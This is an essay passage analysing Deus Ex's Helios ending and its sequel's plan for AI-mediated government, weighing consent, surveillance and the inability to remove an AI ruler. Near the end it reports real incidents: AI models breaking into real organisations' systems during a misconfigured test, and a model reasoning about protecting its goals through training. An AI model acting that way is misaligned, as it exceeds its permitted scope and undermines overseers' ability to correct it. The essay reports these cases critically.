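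Joshua Wolens, who reported Spector's remarks for PC Gamer, argues that developers' politics always show in the choices they allow. He thinks *Deus Ex* is "a pretty liberal game at its core", despite its militias and revolutionaries, and he finds its central idea in Denton's line that people live in a world of terror "when due process fails us". None of the endings includes due process, which is odd if Wolens is right.

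Cuts made for practical reasons also affected the balance. Pacotti told Rock Paper Shotgun about an abandoned White House mission in which the Illuminati had replaced the president with a clone, and Denton rescued the president's daughter. Meeting her would have made it harder to believe in Everett's "compassionate conspiracy". The team cut the White House largely because the software couldn't draw such a big building quickly enough.

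The designers' influence on the choice is clearest in the early pitch for *Majestic Revelations*. It promises that players will decide "for all mankind" whether to live free in chaos or safely in an order that somebody else has designed. It then shows which answer it favors by telling players that they alone can stop the machine. The released game is more neutral, because it leaves out the answer and lets Helios make its own case. But the choice still rests on the pitch's assumption that freedom comes with chaos and order comes with a master. Tong offers Denton freedom with chaos, Everett and Helios offer him order under a master, and nobody offers him a world that is both orderly and free.

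## Does the game present rule by Helios as benevolent or tyrannical?

Helios offers Denton order under a master, and argues that it would rule better than any human. The game gives it good intentions: Helios says it wants to lead people out of the misery of the 2050s, and nothing in the story suggests that it is lying. But it would also rule billions of people without limits and without having asked them. The Deus Ex Wiki describes the result as a "hopefully benevolent cybernetic dictatorship", and people who disagree about the ending mostly disagree about how likely it is that Helios would be benevolent.

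### Helios's case

Helios and Denton argue about government when they first meet at Area 51. *Beyond Choices*, a bachelor's thesis about the game (Davtyan, 2024), recounts that Denton can think of no explanation for a plan to govern the world except human ambition. Helios replies that it has no ambition, which it thinks makes it uniquely fit to govern because human ambitions have so often ended in destruction.

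Denton also calls Helios just a machine. Helios answers with a theory of democracy, which the essayist nulltheorem paraphrases in *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*. According to Helios, people invented checks and balances because they could see how unfit they were to govern themselves. A constitution is therefore already a crude decision-making machine with unpredictable people for parts, and Helios presents itself as a better one.

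Denton answers that democratic competition is valuable even when messy and unstable, because people have to struggle through their disagreements themselves. nulltheorem notes that neither wins the argument. Denton says he'll think about it and walks off.

Helios admits that although it can process the world's messages, it lacks the "human understanding" it needs to rule, which it wants from Denton. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that it is fit to rule because it isn't human.

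### Does Helios really lack ambition?

Helios does lack some of the motives that corrupt human rulers. Bob Page controlled a senator by infecting him and then offering him a place on the vaccine list, but nobody could do that to Helios, because it can't catch the plague. It also has no children to succeed it and no use for a palace. These are advantages over most dictators, and Denton doesn't address them when he defends democracy.

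Helios may have no ambition to be important, but it clearly has an ambition to achieve something enormous. Before Denton agrees to anything, it orders the Hong Kong police to clear the roadblocks and outlaw the triads, according to PC Gamer. It has inherited a network that the National Security Agency hardwired through Daedalus, according to the Deus Ex Wiki, and it wants Denton to give it fuller access. In the closing scene, which TV Tropes transcribes, it tells him, "We can be more if we join... with you."

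Davtyan thinks Helios wants Denton because of its "original goal of creating a utopian society", which it got from Daedalus. The evidence that Daedalus had this goal comes mainly from the design documents. If Davtyan is right, though, the goal undermines what Helios tells Denton. Anyone who wants to perfect the world will need a great deal of power and will find other people in the way, even if they don't want to be admired.

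Those design documents also contain a good reason to doubt that unambitious people are safe. They describe Walton Simons, in Davtyan's summary, as a man with all the qualities of a leader who never wished for the responsibility. Page is insecure, craves recognition, and lives in fear that someone will discover how much he owes to Morgan Everett's genius. Although Simons didn't want to lead, he and Page spread the Gray Death together.

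The merger also undermines Helios's claim to be fit to rule because it lacks human desires, if Denton's contribution is desire, as Tom Francis of PC Gamer thought. The new ruler would then have the desires of a man who loves his brother and has enemies who tried to kill him. Helios might hope to gain Denton's understanding of people without his desires. That would preserve its claim, but a ruler who understands suffering and has no wish to relieve it would be no better than Page.

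### Can one man's mind stand for everyone's?

Helios can already listen to almost everybody, so it must know far more than Denton about what people say they want. Denton's experience can help it decide what matters, but only from one person's point of view.

Suppose Vandenberg has made its first thousand doses of a cure. The doctor at the free clinic in New York wants them for the patients nearest to death. A shipping official wants them for sailors, who could then deliver the next ten thousand. Helios could calculate how many people each plan would save, and by when, but not whether a dying patient has a stronger claim than three strangers who will fall ill next month. Denton and everyone waiting for a dose would have opinions about that.

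Denton's opinion would also depend on the player. Davtyan finished the game twice to see how much Denton could vary. The first Denton killed every enemy he met, including an NSF commander who had surrendered. He ignored the advice of his brother, Paul, and left him to die. Davtyan describes him as "more machine than man". The second Denton spared people when he could, questioned his orders and stayed to fight beside Paul. Helios accepts either of them, though the first would supply little of what Helios says it lacks.

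Davtyan regards Paul as JC's moral compass because Paul keeps reminding his brother that the people they are fighting are human. Paul also has the same kind of machines in his body as JC, and he worked with Daedalus first. If Helios wanted a conscience and Paul was still alive, Paul would be the obvious brother to ask. The game has a practical reason for overlooking him, since the player controls JC, but the choice is harder to explain within the story.

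All rulers, including elected presidents, know only one life from the inside. But presidents have opponents who point out what they have missed, and they eventually have to go back to the voters, whereas Helios proposes to absorb the person who disagrees with it.

An extract from *The Man Who Was Thursday*, included in the annotated text of *Deus Ex*, suggests a better reason for wanting Denton. An anarchist tells the people who govern the world that "The unpardonable sin of the supreme power is that it is supreme". He curses them for being safe, not for being cruel, and says he could forgive them everything if he felt that they had once suffered for an hour as he has. Helios has never suffered like that. Denton has been in a Majestic 12 cell with a kill switch running in his body, so a ruler that included him would at least know what it is like to be under someone else's power, though it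 would still be supreme.

### Can good intentions replace the power to remove a ruler?

Helios more or less claims to be the angelic ruler that James Madison described in 1788. Defending the new American constitution, Madison wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary, and that if angels governed men, the government would need no controls.

Helios agrees with Madison that checks and balances exist because of human weakness, but leaves out that they work by dividing power. A bank may fit its vault with two locks and give the keys to different managers because it can't tell whether either one is entirely trustworthy. Helios's proposal is like replacing both locks with a much better one and giving Helios the only key. This would be quicker, and perfectly safe if Helios is as honest as it claims, but the people it would rule can't tell whether it is.

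Helios's first orders in Hong Kong may include an honest mistake. Clearing the roads lets food and ambulances through. Outlawing the triads may also be well meant, but Majestic 12 was partly responsible for their worst fighting. As Davtyan recounts, its agent Maggie Chow murdered one triad's leader and framed the other triad, the Luminous Path. The Luminous Path's friends include Tracer Tong, who disabled Denton's kill switch, so a ban would punish some of the people who helped to defeat Page. Helios may know all this and have a good reason for the ban. If it doesn't, nobody in Hong Kong can vote it out, and anyone organising a protest has to use its network.

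An invented example shows how reliable Helios would have to be. Suppose that in any year it has a one per cent chance of going badly wrong without realising, and that nobody can then remove it. On average, its subjects would spend about 37 years of the first century under a ruler that had gone wrong. Now suppose elected governments are five times as likely to go wrong in any year, but voters always remove a bad one after four years. On average, 20 good years would be followed by four bad ones. That makes roughly 17 bad years in a century, fewer than half as many as under Helios.

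Helios would do better than elected governments if it were reliable enough. With a yearly risk of failure of one in a thousand, its subjects could expect only about five bad years in the first century. But any failure would be permanent, so the chance that Helios had already failed would grow every year, and after nearly four centuries the elected governments would have the better record. The example makes elected governments look better than they are, because voters don't always remove bad ones. It also leaves out how much faster Helios might end the plague. The main problem for its subjects would be finding out whether the yearly risk was one in a hundred or one in a thousand, because they would have to rely on news that reached them through Helios.

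Denton could have made this practical point, but he defends the struggle of democracy as valuable in itself. That view is respectable, though it is easier to hold for a man who is immune to the Gray Death. A sick person in New York might gladly give up some of that struggle for a dose of the vaccine. But that person would also benefit from the power to dismiss a ruler, because voters could not remove the men who withheld the vaccine.

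Helios could answer most objections to its rule by agreeing to step down if a majority asked, while still running the food deliveries and hospitals until then. A ruler with no ambition should find that promise easy to make, but neither Helios nor Denton raises the idea in the closing scene.

### The signs of benevolence

The game's strongest argument for Helios is the contrast with Page. Everybody in Sector 4 can see what his version of the merger would look like, because he hangs there among the cables connecting him to his machines, and one of his workers already worships him. Compared with Page, an AI that talks about understanding people seems almost modest. But being preferable to Page is a low standard, and Denton has other ways to get rid of Page.

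Helios also asks for Denton's consent. It argues with him, lets him walk away, and still accepts him when he comes back. nulltheorem emphasizes that Helios doesn't override Denton or punish him for resisting, and thinks it waits because it understands that only a human being can supply what it lacks. Less flattering explanations are that Helios needs somebody with hands to release the locks and start the router, and that games generally wait for the player. Its patience also has limits, as the player who attacked Page's generators found.

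Denton learns little about the merger with Helios before he agrees to it. When he asks what will become of him, Helios replies, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." nulltheorem takes this as a serious theory of identity, in which a person is whatever he goes on choosing. Even if that is right, Denton needs to know who will do the choosing once he and Helios have merged. Helios's answer doesn't tell him that, which leaves him with too little information for informed consent.

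Denton then talks himself into the merger, saying, "This is what I was made for, isn't it?" He can sound like a man finding his purpose. Davtyan's thesis describes him as a slave of Majestic 12 whose fight against Page is a fight for his own freedom, though it doesn't apply this reading to the merger. If so, his reason for merging is uncomfortable, because Majestic 12 made him. He is accepting their design for him, with Helios's wishes in place of theirs.

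Helios finally promises to lead humanity "away from this... darkness". The darkness is real, with a plague outside and martial law in force, and the image also suits an AI named after a sun god. A liberator or a missionary could make the same promise, but the first speech after the merger sounds more like a missionary's. The new ruler announces that many people still live in darkness and "must be shown the way", without considering that some of them may have seen the way and rejected it.

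### The signs of tyranny

According to GameBanshee, Helios gives Denton the password "panopticon", which suits an AI built from Daedalus. The word comes from the Greek for "all-seeing". The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it for a prison he designed in the 1780s, with the cells in a ring around an inspection tower. Prisoners would have to behave as though the inspector was always looking.

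The password is weaker evidence about what Helios wants. Its username is "icarus", so Majestic 12 probably chose both before Helios existed. Majestic 12 also ends its technical reports, including the one on connecting Page to Helios, with a Latin motto meaning "knowledge itself is power". Helios has inherited a system designed for tyranny. A kind ruler could inherit one too, but might be expected to dismantle it, or at least let someone oversee its use. Bentham wanted the public to be able to enter his prison and inspect the inspector, but Helios doesn't propose giving the public similar access to Area 51.

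The name Helios isn't entirely reassuring either. In Homer, the sun god sees and hears everything, and when he sees Hephaestus's wife sleeping with Ares, he tells Hephaestus.

Players who find Helios sinister usually mention its voice. It tells Denton that together they can "administrate the world, yes, yes". PC Gamer jokingly lists the habit of saying "yes" among the drawbacks and concludes that "he's clearly evil", though Francis warned his colleagues not to be prejudiced against speech quirks. The quirk is still well chosen, because Helios agrees with its own proposal before anyone else can reply. "Administrate" is just as odd, since people normally use it for a department or a pension fund and Helios applies it to everyone alive.

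The habit disappears in the closing scene, where Helios sounds wistful and its loneliness is more persuasive than its political theory. At the end, Denton gets as far as "Let's do this... I... I..." before the next voice says "We... are one," and he never says "I" again. At the base, Denton can also find a recording of the dying moments of a man named Xavier, who by coincidence breaks off at the same two words.

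In its last sentence, the merged ruler welcomes "the dawning of a new day," which echoes the "new age" that Page promised in the opening scene. Robin Todd wrote both scenes, so the echo may well be deliberate. If it is, it could suggest that players who spent the game stopping Page's new age have brought in a similar one. It could equally mark a contrast, since Page was looking forward to letting bodies pile up in the streets.

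Earlier versions of the story were much less ambiguous. The pitch for *Majestic Revelations*, which The Cutting Room Floor reproduces, describes its machine as "an enemy that sees everything you see". A later villain, Ada, was an AI on a moon base whom the player had to stop in the final mission. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, the design bible describes Ada as an AI that wanted to become "'benevolent' world dictator", with sceptical inverted commas around "benevolent". Daedalus and Helios took over Ada's part in the story. The designers therefore gave the player's possible partner an ambition they had first written for a villain, and they no longer required the player to stop it, although they hadn't shown that it had become harmless.

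### How critics and players have judged it

nulltheorem offers the most sympathetic reading of Helios, by comparing it with a much worse machine. In Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer called AM, built to run a war, becomes conscious. It kills almost everyone and spends more than a century torturing the last five people. For nulltheorem, AM and Helios have the same problem. Both have enormous abilities and no reason to prefer one outcome to another. AM had nobody to turn to and filled the gap with hatred. Helios found Denton. The essay treats the merger as a near miss, because Helios was already giving orders and treating human freedom as a problem when he met it. His willingness to argue proved that he had what it needed.

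The answer depends largely on the closing scene, where Helios describes its existence as "Pure. Disconnected. Alone. Stagnant." The speech is moving but strange, because Helios has been connected to the whole world since it came into being. It says in the same scene that it is Daedalus and Icarus, and Daedalus had Paul, Jock and a French resistance group for company. Perhaps Helios means that it has never shared its thoughts with anyone. It may also be stressing its loneliness because it is asking for something.

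The essay sees a change in Helios, from cold directives at the first meeting to vulnerability at the last. There may be a duller cause. Sheldon Pacotti recalls in Vice that he wrote dialogue for Helios, but the ending was Todd's work. (Pacotti himself expected real AI to arrive quietly, "subtly robbing us of decision-making power", without asking anybody to merge.)

Even if nulltheorem is right about Helios's feelings, the comparison with AM shows only that Helios needed a human at the start. Nulltheorem hopes that Denton's conscience will keep guiding the merged mind, but doesn't say what happens if Denton changes, or if the part of him that argued with Helios doesn't survive.

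Davtyan is more cautious. The thesis describes the merged ruler as a benevolent dictator who combines Helios's logic with Denton's morality and judgment. But Davtyan doesn't think any of the endings is a clear triumph, and asks how Helios and Denton will make sure their solutions keep serving people's well-being. The game leaves that question open.

Other writers have used the ending to consider what it implies about players. *Non Linear Narratives, a Deus Ex Machina?*, an essay on a University of Warwick website, takes "We are our choices" as its motto and discusses how far a game's story can respond to what players do. In that context the line becomes a compliment to the player, and a player might understandably accept an offer that comes with one.

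The staff of PC Gamer completely disagreed about the endings when they discussed them in their office. Tony Ellis refused to "surrender control to a machine", and thought only a Linux programmer could believe that human culture would flourish under one. He objected to machines more than to dictators, since he then chose to rule the world in secret with the Illuminati. The magazine did object to dictatorship, listing as a drawback of the Helios ending that it is the only one with a dictator.

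Francis trusted Denton to merge with Helios because he was playing Denton himself. "Better me than Everett or Page", he wrote. Many players could say the same with some justification, since they know how their own Denton has behaved. The other inhabitants of 2052 have no such assurance, because they could get any player's Denton, including the one from Davtyan's first playthrough. Francis might also have hesitated to live under a merger with a colleague's Denton.

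A fourth member of the magazine's staff, Tim Edwards, rejected all three plans and chose a hidden dance party that players can start with a cheat code.

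## What did the sequel make of the merger?

*Deus Ex: Invisible War* came out in December 2003, with Harvey Smith directing and Sheldon Pacotti among the writers. It is set in 2072 and combines the first game's three incompatible endings. JC Denton killed Bob Page, merged with Helios and blew up Area 51, and the Illuminati rebuilt their power in the aftermath. The Deus Ex Wiki calls the three endings "at least partially canonical". "Partially" is accurate, because none of them turned out quite as JC's advisers had promised.

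The player now controls Alex D, a trainee at the Tarsus Academy, a school for corporate security agents. Alex turns out to be a third Denton clone. The fullest account of what JC and Helios want comes from an early script reproduced in The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex*. The script still has gaps and writers' notes, so some lines may differ in the released game.

### Three endings at once

People in 2072 call the breakdown of the network the Collapse. In the script, a museum guide explains that global communications failed when the Aquinas router disintegrated, and that interdependent industries then failed too, but says the cause "remains unclear". Leila Nassif, who runs the academy in Seattle, tells Alex that JC caused it. Cairo's international airport is now a landfill site.

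Tracer Tong's self-governing villages never appeared. Instead, the World Trade Organization (WTO) runs walled enclaves for people with money, and the poor live outside. PC Gamer takes this as the writers' verdict on Tong's plan, that if people start again from nothing, corporations will take over before an enlightened government can. Tong seems to have reached a similar conclusion. He now does research for JC, and he warns Alex that a former classmate who has joined the enemies of technology might "plunge the world into another Dark Age". No character reminds him that he asked JC for a dark age in 2052.

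Morgan Everett's conspiracy did better. The WTO's great rival is the Order, a religion that combines the older faiths and condemns the WTO's commercialism. The Illuminati secretly run both. Chad Dumier, a former rebel, heads the WTO, and Nicolette DuClare, the daughter of Everett's ally Beth, leads the Order as "Her Holiness". The quarrel gives everybody a side to take and keeps them from asking who is in charge. (According to TV Tropes, even the game's two competing coffee chains turn out to have the same owner.)

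The merger went badly, and neither Helios nor JC knew how to make the partnership Helios had offered work. The first game ended with a voice announcing "We... are one", but in the sequel's script Tong says that the merger was unstable and JC had to go into exile. JC had been promised as ruler of the world, but he hid in Antarctica and spent most of the next twenty years in something close to a coma. One of the creatures looking after him says the merger gave him great power but "threatened him with madness". JC says "The merger is complete" only when Alex passes on an improved version of the biomods, the sequel's name for the machines in their bodies.

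### What JC and Helios propose

JC and his brother Paul founded a secret organisation, ApostleCorp, to give everyone the abilities that Majestic 12 had meant for a few. In the script, the plan has five steps:

1. ApostleCorp redesigns the biomods so that any human body will accept them. Only one person in twenty can take the licensed kind, so in a world of ten billion people they would exclude nine and a half billion. The new kind gets round this by rewriting the recipient's DNA.
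2. JC distributes them worldwide from an old Aquinas node in a Majestic 12 laboratory under Liberty Island.
3. The biomods make everyone healthy, well informed and emotionally stable.
4. Everyone connects to Helios, which comes to understand each person's life and opinions.
5. Helios works out what people think of major legislation, every day or more often, and governs accordingly. It handles all legislative, executive and judicial work.

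The script and the finished game seem to differ on the fourth step. In the script, people connect through special terminals, which JC describes as "very advanced voting booths in every home", and life otherwise goes on as usual. In the released ending, the biomods give Helios access to all human thought. The difference is important because people can walk away from a terminal.

### Why JC calls this democracy

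JC argues that free societies have always assumed people are cruel and unjust, and have therefore divided power to frustrate anyone ambitious, whereas he would rather improve the people. In 2052 Helios used the same assumption to argue that humans were unfit to govern themselves. JC still agrees that they are unfit, but he now wants to make them fit.

JC also points out that people are already unequal in ways that votes don't fix. A rich child in 2072 gets genetic enhancement, training and often biomods, while a poor child gets whatever chance provides. Nassif joined ApostleCorp because of this inequality, which she knows from her relatives who live in the dirt outside Cairo's walls. JC's most persuasive argument is that the technology already exists, and if nobody shares it, the rich will keep using it to get further ahead.

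His other argument comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy. Tocqueville thought general ideas showed the "insufficiency of the human intellect". Lawmakers write rules for whole categories of people because they can't know everybody. God, who sees each person in detail, would not need such rules, and JC thinks Helios wouldn't either.

An invented example shows what this could add to voting. A town of 100 people must choose between a night bus and slightly lower fares. Sixty mildly prefer the lower fares, while the other forty work at night and badly need the bus. In a vote, the bus loses by 60 to 40. Helios could take into account how much each person cares. If the bus matters five times as much to each night worker as the fares do to each of the others, the bus wins by 200 to 60. Helios might also notice that all forty live on two streets,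 and run a smaller bus just for them. An ordinary election, in which people choose between parties every few years, would barely reflect their views on the bus. In this respect, JC can fairly claim to offer more democracy than voting does.

### Who would interpret the wishes?

The night workers win only if Helios decides that the bus matters to each of them more than 1.5 times as much as the fares matter to each of the others. If it puts the figure at 1.4, they lose by 60 to 56. Even if Helios can read minds, it must still decide how to compare one person's need with another's. Anyone can recount 100 ballot papers, but the townspeople couldn't check Helios's figure without reading one another's minds, and they could appeal only to Helios.

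JC overlooks that general rules also help people recognise unfair treatment. If a law treats everyone in the same position alike, a person can tell when an official has treated him worse than his neighbour, but if Helios decides each case separately, he can't tell whether it understands him deeply or is being unfair. Tocqueville might have worried about this too, since the book JC quotes also warns of a mild, protective government that would keep its citizens in permanent childhood.

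It also isn't clear who would do the interpreting. When Alex asks how much of JC is a machine, JC answers, "I am one consciousness. No distinction is possible." Dumier insists that JC has "long since been devoured by the Helios core". TV Tropes says that Dumier is wrong, but that players pursuing the Helios ending can't see the dialogue that proves it. GameBanshee's walkthrough describes what may be the same evidence: if Alex turns on every faction and destroys the Helios uplink, JC returns to life as a mortal man and attacks.

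So JC survived in some form, but that doesn't show how much say he had while he was merged. His opinions have certainly changed. In 2052 he told Helios that the messy struggle of democracy was valuable, but twenty years later he finds the West's pride in its "vast tangle of agencies" comical. In Antarctica he answers Alex's objections much as Helios once answered his. He may simply have changed his mind in that time, but Alex has no way to find out.

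### Consent, privacy and the way out

Alex asks what will happen if some of the ten billion resist. JC replies, "The people will recognize true equality." Even if he is right, their approval would prove little, because the biomods would already have altered their minds. Alex has already asked whether the plan amounts to putting everyone on antidepressants.

ApostleCorp's record on consent is poor. The trainees at Tarsus thought they were preparing for jobs in security. Its scientists watched them in their living quarters and rewrote their DNA without telling them. An earlier version of the biomods nearly killed Paul, and Tong had to freeze him. JC wants to give the new version to everyone on Earth, but Tong names only four people in whom it has worked, including Alex, whose body was already very close to JC's. Even if the procedure killed half the people who underwent it, there would be a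 one in sixteen chance that all four survived.

Dumier warns that the result will be "all of us living inside an ApostleCorp laboratory". This is a good objection, although he and DuClare have been running their own experiment on humanity.

JC handles privacy worse than any other subject. When Alex asks about people who don't want anyone looking into their minds, JC says that Alex will see, on reflection, that the arrangement is for the best, and then quotes Tocqueville. Alex complains that JC hasn't answered the question, and JC replies, "But I did." He seems to think that a mind wise enough to understand everybody would never misuse what it knew. But voters have secret ballots so that they don't need to trust the government that much. Echelon could intercept only what people said or wrote, so they could still keep an opinion to themselves. People also have many thoughts they later reject,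 and Helios would have to decide which thoughts counted as wishes.

Nobody in the script asks JC whether a person could leave the merger, but the game shows what happens to somebody who tries to leave the Omar, black-market traders who have rebuilt their bodies and share a single mind. Leo, one of Alex's fellow trainees, goes to work for them because he wants their upgrades. As TV Tropes recounts, he has second thoughts before the operation on his brain. The Omar calmly tell him that he has already made his choice and that they will wait for him to fall asleep.

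DuClare sends Alex to talk to Leo, arguing that the Omar are "only a shade of gray different than ApostleCorp". JC rejects the comparison, citing his home terminals as the difference. If the finished game replaced the terminals with a permanent connection, his best argument no longer applies. Leo at least agreed at the start, whereas JC's plan would include most people without asking them.

### The four endings

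The factions meet at Liberty Island, where Alex can side with any of them, whatever happened earlier. If Alex chooses the Illuminati, they use the old network to build a worldwide surveillance state that controls communications and the economy. The Templars, a militant movement that murders people who have biomods, would impose a theocracy and suppress the technology. If Alex kills all the leaders, two centuries of war follow, and the Omar inherit a ruined planet.

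To choose JC's plan, Alex talks to him at the Statue and uses the Helios uplink, according to GameBanshee. The ending shows a healthy, educated and peaceful world with rapidly advancing technology. PC Gamer thought it looked like a perfect society and took it as "a big thumbs up from Ion Storm", but TV Tropes reports that players still argue about whether Helios delivers the "first true democracy" or total control. Players can't settle this from the scene, because a world in which Helios had removed everyone's wish to object would look just as peaceful. The alternatives also include a theocracy and two hundred years of war, so many people would choose Helios without wanting it in their heads.

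The first game was about who should rule. In the sequel, JC proposes that everyone should, through Helios. This would be a good answer if people stayed separate enough to want different things, except that Helios would have to weigh their wishes against one another and would therefore keep the final say that made it dangerous in 2052. If people stopped being separate, Helios would have no conflicts to settle, but there would also be nobody to govern. The sequel therefore leaves the question of who should rule mostly unanswered and adds a harder one, whether there will still be individuals to rule. Two of its four endings result in joined minds, one of them because Alex refused to pick a side.

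Nobody in the sequel's script suggests a vote to dismiss Helios, and nobody suggested one in 2052. Such a vote would now be easy to hold, because Helios would be polling people every day.

### A prequel and a fan-made continuation

*Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011), which a different studio made after Ion Storm closed, adds a little about where the AIs came from. It is set in 2027 and features Eliza Cassan, a famous media personality who is really an AI built to influence the news. She begins to question her role and helps the hero against the people she works for, as Daedalus later does. In a scene after the credits, Page tells Everett to search the wreck of a supercomputer called the Hyron Project for technology to use in the "Morpheus Initiative". This suggests that Morpheus, and so perhaps Daedalus, is partly based on someone else's machine. In the 2000 game, Everett takes credit for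 designing Daedalus and doesn't mention any such salvage. Because a later studio added the scene, it is weak evidence of what the original writers intended.

Fans have been making their own continuation of the first game, *Deus Ex: Machine God*, which was at build 0.4.0 and still unfinished when its website last listed the remaining work. It skips the Collapse and begins with JC merging with Helios to unite mankind through "mandatory nanite infusion". The compulsion is central to the story, whereas in *Invisible War* only a few of Alex's questions raise it. The player is Tiffany Savage, a newly augmented agent who sets out to sabotage what the website calls "their authoritarian design", though players can decide whether to go through with it. Savage's own augmentations include telepathy and the power to possess other people, and the developers' task list includes a scene in which the player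 gets into a man's apartment by reading his mind.

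## How is the game used in discussions of AI governance, and do its choices fit the real ones?

People cite *Deus Ex* far more often for surveillance, terrorism and human enhancement than for its AIs. Those who do discuss rule by Helios are mostly players, bloggers, games critics and students. There is no good evidence that the game has influenced AI policy or research, and it doesn't seem to be a standard example on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people debate AI risk at length. Sheldon Pacotti, the game's lead writer, has made the most substantial contribution, in an essay and interviews about where technology is heading.

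### Who cites the game, and for what?

Discussions of the game most often bring up surveillance and terrorism. Richard Wordsworth, who interviewed Pacotti for Kotaku's *How Deus Ex Predicted the Future* (2014), thought a captured NSF leader's complaints about taxes and cameras could have come from that year's newspapers. Pacotti told him that the game's most accurate prediction was its picture of terrorism, in which both sides use symbolic acts and compete to "write the script". The Russian magazine *Mir Fantastiki* credits *Deus Ex* with foreseeing the 11 September attacks, the pandemic, mass surveillance and AI. Gavin Annand's *Conspiracy, Prescience, and Deus Ex* (Superjump, April 2025) uses the game to discuss conspiracy theories and inequality.

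Some of the game's apparent predictions were accidental. The Twin Towers are missing from its New York skyline, which looked uncanny after 2001, but Wordsworth attributes their absence to memory constraints. Jimmy Maher, a historian of computer games, complains in *Deus Ex* (November 2026) that admirers make claims with only a "tangential relationship" to the game. Fans long believed, for example, that JC Denton's initials stood for Jesus Christ. Spector confirmed in 2017 that they did, but explained that he used to say "Jesus Christ, Denton!" to a friend of that name whose helpfulness could be irritating.

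Writers on human enhancement usually prefer the prequels, whose hero has mechanical arms. In *The Human Future Remains Unchosen*, Munkittrick (2011) used *Human Revolution* to argue that progress is a choice, as is failing to choose. In about 2012 the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation, presented a documentary comparing the game's technology with real artificial limbs and eyes. In *Future Imperfect*, a Dutch bachelor's thesis, de Gruijl (2020) treats two of the prequels as a corrective to the industry's optimism about augmentation. In *Между человеком и машиной* ("Between Human and Machine"), Khamadeev (2026) asks how realistic the series' artificial muscles are. Geraci's article on games and transhumanism also belongs in this group.

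Elon Musk is the best-known technologist to cite the game, and he too cites it in connection with enhancement. *Brain implants, dark conspiracies, and digital gods* (Dodds, 2022) recounts that when asked in 2020 whether Neuralink, his brain-implant company, could help deaf people hear, Musk said it could, and that it could also extend hearing beyond the normal range. He added "Deus Ex." He has also described Neuralink's long-term aim as a symbiosis with AI, so that governments and large corporations don't monopolise intelligence. That sounds like Denton's merger with Helios, but Musk doesn't make the connection in the remarks Dodds quotes. Austin Grossman told Dodds that Musk plainly imagines himself as Denton when "Musk is the one with power".

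Rule by AI gets much less attention, and most of it comes from people explaining which ending they chose. A critic for Rock Paper Shotgun merged with Helios because he thought a truly benevolent dictatorship would be the fairest form of government, though he also called it impossible. *Deus Ex Blockchain*, a blog post from about 2017, is more enthusiastic and recommends AI government as a "wise and impartial mechanism" for dealing with human egos. On a games forum, worldwideweird objected that "a 'benevolent' (for whom?) dictator is still a dictator" (worldwideweird and St. Martyne, 2008, *Choice*). The same player distrusted computers in general and invited sceptics to think of their own PC.

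Davtyan's thesis and nulltheorem's essay are longer and more careful, but they interpret the story and don't propose anything for real governments. McKenzie Wark's *Gamer Theory*, a 2007 book that the Institute for the Future of the Book put online, is even further from AI governance. It reads the endings as a map of the "military entertainment complex".

### What Pacotti expected of AI

Pacotti gave his fullest forecast to Liam Butler in Vice, in 2015 or 2016. Even while writing lines for Morpheus, Daedalus, Icarus and Helios, he doubted that AI would take the form of a humanlike mind. He expected it to enter daily life through dull, useful tools and to take over decisions a little at a time. He gave the example of satellite navigation, saying that many people had told him "the GPS" made them take a wrong turn, and he thought AI might take over driving next. He expected each advance to seem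 mundane once people were used to it.

He thought AI would end up running the world, especially business, but that its only ideologies would be "macroeconomics and logistics". A truly autonomous, self-motivated machine intelligence seemed to him as far off as it had in 2000, and "probably beyond the 2052 timeframe of Deus Ex".

The first part of this forecast looks good in late 2026. In October, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that an AI could now prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of creams and similar products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot is very close to what Pacotti described, and it is as dull as he expected.

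The second part has aged badly. In November 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models now succeed about half the time at tasks, largely in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They also sometimes act in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic, a leading AI company, described four such cases in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

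Pacotti specified an intelligence that is "self-motivated" as well as autonomous, and self-motivation is harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that its models had recklessly pursued the tasks they were given, which isn't the same as having purposes of their own. But in October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which reported that a Chinese model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Nobody has built Helios, but 2052 now looks like a very cautious date for an AI that acts by itself.

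Millions of people now talk to AIs in ordinary sentences, much as Denton talks to Morpheus in Pacotti's script. Pacotti himself doubted that this would happen soon, and he had good reason. He had tendinitis and dictated more than 8,000 lines of the game's dialogue to a speech-recognition program. In Salon's *Are we doomed yet?* (2003), he recalled that every such program he had used confused "was" with "wasn't".

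He also told Vice that he hadn't expected Western governments to be so eager to use databases of human activity to anticipate wrongdoing as well as investigate it. Companies may be following them. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Huge Surveillance System to Spy on Anti-AI Activists*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to monitor protesters and predict "threat engagement" before it happened. If the report is right, this is uncomfortably similar to Daedalus's original job, though a company watching for threats to itself has nothing like Daedalus's access to everybody's messages.

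When Kotaku asked Pacotti what he would change if he were writing the game again, he chose automation. He called it the "more apocalyptic change", because employers no longer needed ordinary people for tasks like organising a filing cabinet. He thought the conspirators in a new version would have to take this into account.

### His case against secrecy

Pacotti's Salon essay is mostly about engineered diseases and microscopic machines, but its argument is also relevant to AI. He expected software to make dangerous knowledge usable by almost anyone. A blueprint for a nuclear bomb is useless without a reactor, which satellites can see, but someone with the right equipment might one day make a virus from a file.

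Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed that people respond to the same danger by giving up certain lines of research. Inspectors would enforce this through a system like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". Pacotti replied that the plan wouldn't work. Courts had already failed to suppress a program for copying DVDs, written by a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and even if every government and company agreed to stop, "kooks and hackers" would continue the research.

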